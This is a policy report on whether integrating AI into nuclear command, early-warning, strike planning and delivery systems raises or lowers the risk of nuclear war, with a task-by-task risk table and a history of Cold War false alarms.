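# Does Integrating AI into Nuclear Forces Raise or Lower the Risk of Nuclear War?

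## What would it mean for AI to raise or lower the risk of nuclear war?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer report that all nine are modernizing their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). AI is entering, or may soon enter, the systems that warn of missile attack, analyze intelligence, draw up war plans and guide some weapons. Analysts disagree about whether this makes nuclear war more or less likely. Some expect better warning and fewer human mistakes, while others expect machine errors, faster-moving crises and new threats to the forces each side relies on to retaliate.

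The debate comes at a bad time for nuclear diplomacy. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and nuclear-armed states are focusing on deterrence instead of cooperation, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

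### What the command system has to do

Nuclear forces serve mainly to deter. A state gives its rivals a strong reason not to launch a nuclear attack if they believe it could still retaliate with a devastating one of its own. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform the leaders who may order the use of nuclear weapons, and carry their orders to nuclear forces.

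The American nuclear command system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), and it grew piece by piece over decades. In an attack, the steps would be roughly these. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere then track it through the middle of its flight. Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is, the president confers with senior advisers, and an authenticated order goes out to missile silos, submarines and bombers. A Russian land-based missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, so all of this has to happen in less time than that. The president would have only a few minutes to confer, though the Department of Defense expects the discussion to cover the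 odds of military success and the diplomatic and legal consequences, and perhaps to include allies. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) also lists the job of keeping control of the surviving forces after the first strikes.

American officials require that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise, which they sum up as "always" and "never." The official terms are positive control for the first requirement and negative control for the second (Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*).

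Measures to ensure that nuclear weapons "always" work when properly ordered can conflict with measures to ensure that they are "never" used otherwise. Feaver (2017) described this problem to the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Much of the system serves "never". Sensors inside a warhead block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact physical sequence of a real use, codes let crews check that an order is genuine, and electronic locks disable a stolen bomb. Other measures serve "always", such as communications that can survive an attack, or advance permission for lower commanders to launch if they lose contact with the president. Advance permission makes it pointless for an enemy to start a war by killing the president, but it also makes it more likely that a confused or disobedient officer will fire without cause. Giles David Arceneaux, a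 political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states create dangerous conditions when they hand launch ability to lower commanders early in a crisis. Feaver saw no permanent solution, only a balance that leaders must keep adjusting as politics and technology change, which now includes adjusting it for AI.

### Stability is several things

Most of the literature discusses nuclear danger in terms of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to provoke a rival. The RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which drew on workshops with AI researchers and nuclear specialists, divides strategic stability by the length of time it covers.

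First-strike stability holds when neither side can launch a surprise attack without expecting devastating retaliation. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect that ability largely by hiding weapons on submarines or moving them around on trucks. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system, and anything that makes such attacks look feasible weakens first-strike stability.

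Crisis stability concerns confrontations that last days or weeks, like those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s. It holds when the crisis itself does not push either side to escalate or to strike first for fear of being attacked. Leaders in a crisis dread looking weak, and they move nuclear forces around to show resolve, which the other side can easily misread. Arms-race stability concerns a period of years, and it holds when neither side gains enough from new weapons to set off a cycle of buildup and response.

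A state cannot maximize all of these at once. Geist and Lohn give the example of a huge, automatic retaliation. It is close to ideal against a surprise attack, because the attacker cannot hope that the victim will hesitate or that a strike on the capital will leave nobody to give the order. In a crisis, they write, the same arrangement is "a recipe for disaster". A clash or a misread signal could lead to a nuclear war that nobody intended, and an automatic response removes the pause in which somebody might notice the mistake. Calling an AI system "stabilizing" is therefore incomplete, since the system may deter a surprise attack and still make the next crisis worse.

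Stability does not guarantee a low risk of war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) defines stability as a balance in which states feel no pressure to start or escalate a war, so that any war that occurs is deliberate. By that definition, a perfectly stable world could still have a nuclear war if one side decided that its core interests required it. Judging whether AI raises or lowers the risk therefore means considering the different ways a war could begin.

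### Adding up the routes to war

The SIPRI paper divides escalation into deliberate, inadvertent and accidental, as is standard in the literature. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A government that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance, or it might conclude that a nuclear attack on it is imminent and strike first. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold unknowingly, for example by bombing a radar or communications site that turns out to serve the rival's nuclear forces. Escalation is accidental when it results from error or unauthorized action. The classic case is a false warning of attack, such as the one a Soviet system produced in 1983.

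An analyst can file any imaginable nuclear war under whichever of these routes started it, so the chances add up:

P(nuclear war) = P(deliberate) + P(inadvertent) + P(accidental)

Each term is the chance, over a fixed period such as a decade, that the first use of nuclear weapons comes about in that way. Some cases are hard to classify. A leader who launches because of a false alarm acts on purpose, but the war counts as accidental because the launch would not have happened without the error. Analysts may well classify the war differently if the leader misread the enemy's intentions rather than a radar screen. These choices do not affect the total, as long as analysts count each war once.

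AI's effect on the total risk of nuclear war depends on how much it raises or lowers the risks of deliberate and accidental war. Automatic retaliation lowers the risk of deliberate war if it persuades an enemy that a surprise attack cannot succeed, but it raises the risk of accidental war because a malfunction can get closer to causing a launch before a person stops it. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how large each risk was to begin with. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact about such a system and disagree about whether it makes nuclear war more likely, because one thinks surprise attack is the main danger and the other worries mostly about malfunctions.

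AI can also have opposite effects on a single term. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that faster pattern recognition in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, while a model's false report of an attack could push them toward war. Here the accidental term depends on the number of false alarms that reach a leader multiplied by the chance that the leader acts on each one. Suppose AI halves the number of false alarms, but leaders grow so used to a reliable machine that they become three times as likely to believe a false alarm and act on it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. With these invented figures, the risk from false alarms rises by half even though the warning system itself has improved.

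The designers of any detector face a statistical form of the always/never dilemma when they choose how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms, but the system then fails to report more real attacks. A rival who learns that an attack might go unreported has a little more reason to consider one, so reducing the risk of accidental war in this way may somewhat increase the risk of deliberate war.

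Arms races change all three terms of the sum in later years. They have no term of their own because building new weapons does not itself start a war. A forecast that extends only to the next crisis will leave this effect out.

### Where the AI sits

Public debate tends to begin with an algorithm that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Hays records that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decision. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. These pledges concern the moment of decision, but most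 of AI's plausible effects arise elsewhere, and it helps to distinguish four things.

AI inside the command system would help to detect launches, combine sensor data, prepare target plans or advise on options. A human may still make the final choice but depend on the AI for nearly everything they know about the situation. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when events move so fast that they have to.

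AI in delivery vehicles raises a different worry, that there would be no crew to exercise judgment or obey a recall. Better warning data would not address this. The usual example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear warhead and find its own way past defenses. Horowitz notes disagreement over how close it is to deployment.

AI can affect nuclear risk even when it is used only in conventional forces. With AI, drones and sensors might help a state find a rival's missile trucks, which conventional precision weapons could then destroy. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI give the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that supports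 both kinds of forces. The attacker may intend a conventional operation, but the victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* extends the concern to intelligence software and language models well outside the nuclear chain of command, because their output can still shape what leaders believe in a crisis.

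The belief that a rival has such AI can also do harm, even when it is false. Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking an enemy's missiles needs only to look capable to be destabilizing. A government that fears for its deterrent may build more weapons or prepare to launch them faster. They add that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works, presumably because the threatened side can still use its weapons and has a reason to do so before it loses them. The European Leadership Network (2025) also traces AI's effect on deterrence through states' perceptions and countermeasures.

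Analysts divide this subject in various ways. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) has separate headings for the command system, the credibility of second-strike forces, and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons. A promise to keep humans in charge of launch addresses the first but does little for the other two.

### Rules, learned patterns and language models

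Whether nuclear forces already use AI depends on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Horowitz, looking at some of the same Cold War systems, writes that they did not involve AI. They disagree because they mean different technologies. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as to report a certain event when a sensor detects a certain signal. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Missile warning still relies on rules of this kind, with human operators to check the result. A machine-learning system instead learns patterns from data. It can pick out signals that nobody knows how to describe in a rule, but its reasoning is often hard to inspect, and it can be brittle,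 failing abruptly on cases unlike those it was trained or tested on. An enemy can also try to deceive it by tampering with its training data or its inputs. Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and draft analysis in ordinary prose. They can produce fluent statements that are false, and Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI warn that users may overrate their abilities because they are easy to converse with.

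These differences affect what we can learn from history. The 1983 alarm is good evidence that computers in nuclear warning can fail, but weaker evidence about how a learned model would fail, because the system that raised it did not use machine learning.

### Why the sum is so hard to work out

Nobody has measured any of the three terms. There has been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed states, but this is weak evidence of how high the risk has been. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, so a nuclear exchange has been possible for about 77 years. If the risk had been a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for all 77 years would have been about 46 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 93 percent. The record is compatible with both figures, which differ by a factor of ten, so we could hardly tell from it whether a technology had doubled the risk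 or cut it in half. Engineers also lack real examples, so anyone who trains an algorithm to recognize a nuclear attack must use simulated data, as Horowitz observes.

Secrecy makes the risk harder to judge, since outsiders cannot inspect the systems that AI would join. Even insiders struggle to assess them. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* quotes General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, praising the existing command system as resilient and reliable and then admitting that he could not really explain why it was. Kevin Chilton, who led the command before him, said in 2023 that he lacked the current information to assess the system's robustness, but he had left the post twelve years earlier, so his remark proves little. Hyten's remark is a problem for everyone in this debate, because they need to know how safe the system is now to judge whether AI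 would make it safer.

Nuclear forces also use little AI that researchers could study. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes uses in maintaining the warhead stockpile and in some parts of the command system. Mishra and Reiner found narrow tools in support roles such as monitoring, maintenance and training. American early-warning systems remain semi-automated, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), and their ongoing modernization includes the question of how to add AI. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* lists unreliable output among the reasons adoption may be slow. Horowitz concludes that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. Analysts rely instead on argument, simulation, the record of older machines, and experiments on people who work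 with automation in other fields.

Even a reliable measurement from one country might not apply to another. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, so a false alarm could trigger a launch before anyone corrected it. China and India usually store their warheads apart from the launchers, so the same software with the same error rate would add less to their risk of accidental nuclear war, as long as they keep doing so.

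## What would AI do in nuclear forces, task by task?

How much danger AI adds depends on the job it does and on how the country using it stores its warheads. AI could take on about ten jobs in a nuclear force. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, Hruby and Miller (2021) judged the benefit, risk and effect on stability of most of them. Hruby had earlier directed Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons.

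The table starts with the tasks that move information up to the leaders, then covers those that carry orders down to the weapons, and ends with the launch decision. Nobody has measured how quickly people would catch each kind of error, so the times are rough estimates based on how fast each job is normally done.

| Task | What AI would do | Claimed benefit | Characteristic failure | Time for a person to catch it | Route to war |
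|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and warning | Spot launches in satellite and radar data and predict their paths | Earlier and more accurate warning | False alarm or missed attack | Minutes at most | Accidental; deliberate if a rival hopes to strike unseen |
| Intelligence fusion | Combine images, intercepts and reports into one picture | Fuller view of what a rival is doing | Labels routine activity as preparation for attack | Hours to weeks, if someone rechecks the raw data | Inadvertent or deliberate |
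| Planning of strike options | Choose routes, match weapons to targets, forecast results | Faster and more specific plans | Wrong assumption about defenses or the enemy's reply | Months in peacetime, minutes under attack | Deliberate or inadvertent |
| Advice to leaders | Summarize the situation and compare responses | More options in less time | Confident but wrong forecast | Minutes to days | Deliberate or inadvertent |
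| Authentication and transmission of orders | Check people and messages, flag anomalies | Harder for an impostor to get through | Rejects a real order or accepts a false one | Seconds to minutes | Accidental; deliberate if a rival doubts that orders will arrive |
| Network routing | Find working links when others fail | Orders get through under attack | Sends traffic over a dead or compromised link | Minutes | Inadvertent or deliberate |
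| Cyber defense | Detect and block intrusions | Faster detection, better attribution | Misses a new kind of attack or shuts down a healthy system | Minutes to months | Accidental or inadvertent |
| Maintenance and logistics | Predict which parts will fail | Fewer breakdowns | Clears a faulty part | Days to months | Little direct effect |
| Guidance of delivery vehicles | Steer around defenses, find targets | Weapons more likely to arrive | Wrong course or target | Possibly never, once out of contact | Accidental or inadvertent |
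| Launch decision | Order retaliation without a person | Retaliation even if leaders die | Launches on false data | None, unless a person must approve | Accidental |

### Planning strikes

An American president ordering a nuclear strike would choose from a library of plans written in advance. Hays reports that US Strategic Command can also adapt plans during a crisis to offer smaller or more specific strikes. AI could speed up some of this work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) gives the example of finding the best flight path for a cruise missile. Hruby and Miller note that estimating blast and radiation, accounting for weather and population, takes sophisticated calculation but not necessarily AI. They see more use for AI in forecasting, where a system might play both sides of a conflict many times to estimate the likely outcome of each option.

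The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a model that would give commanders the odds of each enemy response, such as a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack on the American base in Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander could also ask which of several strikes was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

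Planners can check a flight path against terrain and known defenses, but they can't check the 10 percent estimate. Testing a forecaster's odds takes many cases with known outcomes, and no nuclear-armed state has ever had to respond to a nuclear strike. Self-play works for the board game Go because the rules are fixed and there is a clear winner, but the rules of a nuclear crisis are partly secret. SIPRI (2024) points out that nuclear-armed states deliberately keep their red lines vague, so the prediction commanders most want from a model would be a guess. Planners may also build their own misunderstanding of a rival into the model's rules or data, as Hruby and Miller warn. A president who sees a low percentage could then believe that a limited strike is safer than anyone has grounds to think.

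Lin thinks AI can help select targets in advance, when people can review the result, but that using it to do so in real time is riskier. Hruby and Miller imagine a future system that would pick targets just before launch to get around missile defenses. They recommend that any AI tool for comparing responses always include non-nuclear ones.

### Getting orders through

An American launch order is a short encrypted message that goes out over several channels at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio from aircraft. Two people have to act on it before a weapon can launch. Software monitoring the network could find links that still work, or set up new ones, faster than human operators could.

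Hruby and Miller expect AI routing of communications to be stabilizing. American and Russian doctrine both allow for a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, and a network that recovers quickly might make the damage easier to tolerate. Bombers and command posts would benefit more than submerged missile submarines because they have more links to choose from. The submarines depend on very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater, and better routing cannot give them another way to receive messages. Operators would probably notice a routing failure within minutes, but in a war they might assume that an enemy had destroyed a command post that went silent.

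AI could also help control who gets near the weapons. The US military continuously evaluates the reliability of people who work with them, based on factors such as debt, drug use and mental health. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying records for a person to review, and could recognize authorized staff by patterns such as the way they walk. He argues that this would strengthen human control.

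If the software were added to the existing checks, an impostor would have to get past one more barrier, though someone genuine would occasionally be delayed. If it replaced a guard or a second officer, the impostor might have an easier time. Hays makes a similar point about permissive action links, the electronic locks on most American nuclear weapons. Their designers made the final steps slow so that people would have a last chance to intervene, and automation designed for speed could remove that delay.

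### Defending the network

The American command system is moving from analog to digital equipment, which gives hackers more to attack. Hruby and Miller think the system may need AI defenses. Civilian networks have used automated defenses of this kind since at least 2005, in spam filters, antivirus programs and intrusion detectors. AI can examine more traffic than human staff can, and it may help identify an intruder from patterns of behavior. Identifying the intruder could matter a great deal in a crisis, because a government that finds someone inside its launch network needs to know whether a rival is preparing a first strike.

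Good cyber defenses reassure a state that its weapons will work and make a rival less confident that hacking will succeed. Hruby and Miller therefore consider them potentially stabilizing, unless only one state gets them.

The defensive software is also a new target for attackers. An intruder could alter its algorithms or feed it false data, and staff might not notice because they cannot trace how it produces its results. Hruby and Miller raise the possibility that a third party could plant false signs of an incoming missile attack. SIPRI reports that making a machine-learning system harder to manipulate often makes it worse at detecting novel threats.

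Hruby and Miller also wrote in 2021 that attackers were not yet successfully using AI to learn and improve their methods. That claim now looks dated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a September 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic with evidence that states and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber and military-related activities.

### Maintenance

AI can predict when a part is about to fail so that crews can replace it in time. Lin considers maintenance a good place to gain experience with AI because most errors would be minor inconveniences. He notes that the US Air Force chose an AI-enabled maintenance program as its standard system in 2023. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general writing for the Arms Control Association, similarly sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety.

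A model that wrongly cleared the same faulty part across a whole fleet would be worse. This would not start a war, but it could leave a deterrent weaker than its owner believed. Equipment that sits idle for years also produces few failures for a model to learn from.

### Weapons without crews

All ballistic missiles fly without a crew, but Hruby and Miller do not call them autonomous because people choose the target and course before launch. A fully autonomous weapon could avoid interceptors, loiter, identify a target or return home without human involvement. By their definition, no state had a fully autonomous nuclear weapon in 2021.

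Even Russia's Poseidon drone may fall short of that definition. Its warhead is so large that it has little need to find a precise target, so Hruby and Miller infer that its operators would set the detonation point in advance. President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that Poseidon was about to finish testing, though its readiness remains disputed. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to stay in the air for days and perhaps change course. According to SIPRI, the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un has called for AI in nuclear torpedoes. The American B-21 bomber is designed to fly with or without a crew, but the plans Hruby and Miller describe keep all its nuclear missions under human control.

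States want such weapons mainly to get past missile defenses. If they work, they strengthen second-strike capability and so discourage a surprise attack. But a rival cannot tell where a loitering weapon is headed and may assume that it is the target. An enemy can also jam or fake satellite navigation signals cheaply.

Another problem is that nobody can recall an underwater drone while it crosses an ocean. The crossing could take days, which is long enough for a war to end or for the warning that prompted the launch to turn out false. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but its flight lasts only about half an hour. Hruby and Miller mention a proposal by the policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect. Hruby and Miller prefer a ban on all fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now, partly because they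 think that ban would be easier to verify.

### How the ratings differ

Hruby and Miller rate reliable communications, in which they include cyber defense, most favorably and automatic retaliation least favorably. Fully autonomous delivery also ranks near the bottom. They expect AI in early warning to be stabilizing if it is used with existing satellites and radars and states manage the risk of error. They think it could be seriously destabilizing if it is used with new sensor networks that could also monitor mobile missiles or guide missile defenses. They are less consistent about decision support, which covers both describing events and listing possible responses. They call it "relatively low risk" in their summary, but write in their comparison of tasks that its risks need close consideration.

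Lin does not rank tasks. He argues from five principles:

- People remain the most important element of nuclear command.
- The risk of an AI system depends on the nuclear posture around it. For example, a state without vulnerable land-based missiles has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false.
- States should not count on agreements to limit AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is really doing.
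- States can still reduce the risk from their own systems by choosing uses carefully.
- Some uses of AI can increase human control.

Lin lists six signs that a use of AI carries lower risk: mistakes do little harm, civilian industry is pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear way to tell whether the output was right, the rest of the system can run without the AI, and someone can prevent the worst consequences if the AI fails. Lin says these signs have no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many are present.

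Maintenance shows nearly all of Lin's signs of lower risk. Network routing shows several, since civilian firms do it and it is clear whether a message has arrived, but it leaves no time for review. Network routing therefore looks somewhat riskier by Lin's signs than in Hruby and Miller's ranking.

The larger disagreement is about advice. Lin singles out recommending actions as a poor use of AI because recommendations rest on judgments nobody can check, such as what an enemy intends. Hruby and Miller list decision support among the most likely and more manageable uses. Lin is more convincing about forecasts of enemy behavior. Hruby and Miller's optimism is easier to defend for narrower tools that find vehicles in an image or summarize known facts, because someone can check the answer.

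SIPRI's 2024 paper describes obstacles that affect every task, such as scarce data and weak protection against manipulation, rather than rating each task separately. Because of these obstacles, it is less encouraging about cyber defense than Hruby and Miller. It also reports an argument that states will keep to rule-based systems in nuclear forces because the consequences of failure would be so severe.

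### Does risk grow with closeness to launch?

Hruby and Miller's ranking roughly follows a common rule, that AI becomes more dangerous the closer it gets to the launch decision. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar when it asks for stricter oversight wherever a failure could directly affect escalation. A simple model shows why the rule is plausible. Suppose an error has to get past several people before it can cause a launch:

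P(error causes launch) = e × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here e is the chance that the error occurs, and each q is the chance that one of the later checks misses it, given that the earlier checks missed it too. If each check misses one error in ten, regardless of whether the others miss it, an error gets through one time in a thousand when three checks follow it and one time in ten when only one does.

But the checks may not be independent. If all three people look at the same faulty picture of events and the first accepts it, the other two probably will too. The second and third values of q are then close to 1, and the error gets through almost one time in ten, however far upstream it began. These figures are invented, but they show how much the rule depends on the checks being independent.

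Shanahan makes this objection about American forces, where errors could spread from systems outside the nuclear chain of command without leaders knowing that AI had shaped what they were seeing. The connections are deliberate. General John Hyten said in 2020 that the nuclear command system would exchange information with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon project to link the sensors and forces of all the services. Analysts widely expect that project to use AI. Hruby and Miller themselves warn that a mistaken analysis could pass from conventional systems into the nuclear one.

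Software in those outer systems also runs continuously, so it has far more chances to be wrong than software that runs only during an attack. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) adds that operators may lose skills as they come to rely on AI, which would weaken every later check.

AI can cause a nuclear crisis without sending anything to the nuclear command system, for instance if a state lets it attack satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

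The rule also exaggerates some dangers. Software that checks a crew member's identity is very close to the weapon, but if it only adds a barrier, its usual failure is to block someone it should have let through. That weakens the "always" requirement, that weapons work when properly ordered, but not the "never" requirement, that they are not used otherwise.

It is better to judge each use of AI by how many independent checks remain afterward, and whether anyone has time to use them, than by how close it is to the launch. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, includes a similar test among its factors, which are the role of humans, AI's effect on the balance between offense and defense, and whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure. By this standard, intelligence fusion is more dangerous than its distance from the launch suggests, because so many people rely on the result. Automatic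 launch without human approval is still the worst case because no checks remain.

### What is in use

Besides missile warning, rule-based software already helps with the secure transmission of launch orders, targeting and guidance, according to SIPRI. Learned systems are used mainly in related areas. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, applies them to surveillance imagery. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that AI already contributes to early warning by monitoring airspace, but the system Lin cites watches the skies around Washington, a much smaller task than assessing a missile attack. Rhombus Power, an American company, claims to have alerted government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches.

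Other systems are in development or have been tested. By 2021 the US-Canadian command that receives missile warnings was reportedly helping to build Pathfinder, an AI system to combine military, commercial and government sensor data. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths in cluttered data, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software agents to defend critical networks. American military branches have tried language models in war games, and China has reportedly used one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, in combat simulations.

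SIPRI judged in 2024 that none of the newer projects it surveyed was a fully operational advanced capability, though AI models have improved greatly since.

As far as public sources show, AI that calculates the odds of nuclear retaliation, picks targets in the last minutes or vets weapons staff is still only a proposal, and AI does not control launches. Lin writes that nobody has seriously suggested letting it do so, although Hruby and Miller quote two American military educators who came close by recommending an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" according to decisions made beforehand.

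Sources disagree about how far governments intend to integrate AI into their nuclear forces. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. That was probably too strong, because General Anthony Cotton had told Congress six months earlier that there were opportunities to move toward adopting machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture." Hays found in January 2026 that Strategic Command was exploring AI but that the United States had not explicitly decided to use it at the critical points of nuclear decision-making.

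By September 2026, AI had begun to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, according to Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to support intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice. Her definition includes the wider information environment, so some of this may be the indirect use that Shanahan already thought almost certain. Less is public about other countries. Russia has announced AI for its national defense command center, but researchers at its defense ministry describe opaque and unreliable models as a major obstacle to using AI in the missile forces.

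The United States, Britain and France have each promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Lin notes that it is unclear whether keeping humans "in the loop" also covers the assessment of early-warning data or the recommendation of targets.

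## How often do people and existing systems make dangerous mistakes?

Anyone who claims that AI would reduce human errors in nuclear forces needs a baseline for comparison. The best public figures come from the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a series of false alarms led Congress to investigate.

### Counting the alarms

American officers handled a possible attack in three stages. A first sign from any sensor led to a missile display conference, in which duty officers at four command posts compared what they saw. If the head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president.

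Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 78 display conferences on possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Four alarms in those eighteen months escalated to a threat assessment conference. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists between 43 and 255 display conferences a year about possible threats from 1977 to 1983. There were 999 in all, or about one every two and a half days. Only six threat assessment conferences took place in that period, so officers dismissed more than 99 percent of the alarms at the first stage.

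Even the number of serious alarms is uncertain. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a threat assessment conference on June 6, 1980. But a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the alarm below that level.

### What went wrong

On October 3, 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile headed toward the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat on the call that it had high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered alerting the defense secretary but held off, partly because no second radar had confirmed the track.

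Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing the computers had somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

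Accounts conflict on how close this came to disaster. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack, and had ruled out an attack in under six minutes. Documents that the National Security Archive published later describe 1,400 missiles on the screens and NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, wrote that Brzezinski had been a minute away from phoning the president. Neither man is an ideal source, since Brown had a department to defend and Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later.

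In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them attack messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their planes and started the engines. Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, engineers set off the alarm again when they recreated the conditions to find the fault.

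On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and no radar had confirmed the launches.

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a missile attack conference, because the warning reached Russia's leaders, who had to decide whether to retaliate.

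More recent incidents have involved mishandled weapons or messages. In 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, thinking the missiles carried no warheads, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile alert to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. According to one account in Unredacted's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert*, most people in town carried on getting their coffee. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

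### Who made the mistake and who caught it

| Incident | Who or what caused it | Who or what caught it | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon radar alarm, October 1979 | Radar mistook debris for a missile | Duty officer, because no second radar agreed | Better classification of radar tracks |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Staff tested software on the live system | Officers who checked the sensors | A separate test site |
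| NORAD chip, June 1980 | Faulty chip and poor message design | Officers who checked the sensors | Error checks on outgoing messages |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles | Petrov | Better classification of satellite data |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Officials failed to pass on a notice | Russian officers and leaders, who waited | Automatic sharing of launch notices |
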